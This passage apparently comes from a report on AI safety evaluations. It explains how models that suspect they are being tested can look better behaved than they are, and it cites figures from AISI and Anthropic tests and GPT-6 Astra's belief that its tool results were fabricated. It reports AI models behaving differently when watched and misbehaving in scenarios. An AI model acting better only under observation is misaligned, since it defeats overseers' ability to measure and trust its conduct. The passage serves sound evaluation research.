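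### Models that suspect a test

Controlled tests avoid the bias in what people report, but a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects 2% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If a later version suspects 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though the model behaves just as badly in real use.

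Something like this may have happened in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, so suspicion probably did little to lower its 60% rate. The later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognizing tests. Opus 5.5 had no deliveries in 300 runs. By the 3/n rule, that would normally put its rate below about 1%, but only for situations that the model doesn't tell apart from the test.

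Other assessments have the same weakness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models. In separate tests, UK AISI found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish test scenarios from real conversations when asked to. Looking only at runs where a model voices no suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

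This also complicates comparisons of models before and after approval training. If training makes a model better at recognizing tests, its measured failure rate will fall even if it fails just as often in real use. The apparent improvement may be largest in the strange, high-stakes scenarios that testers use to stand in for rare inputs.

Suspicion can also raise a measured rate, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. But models sometimes have the same belief in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that this happens in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, and Mythos 5 described its real target as part of the exercise. The researchers therefore recommend that testers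 treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing around it is real.
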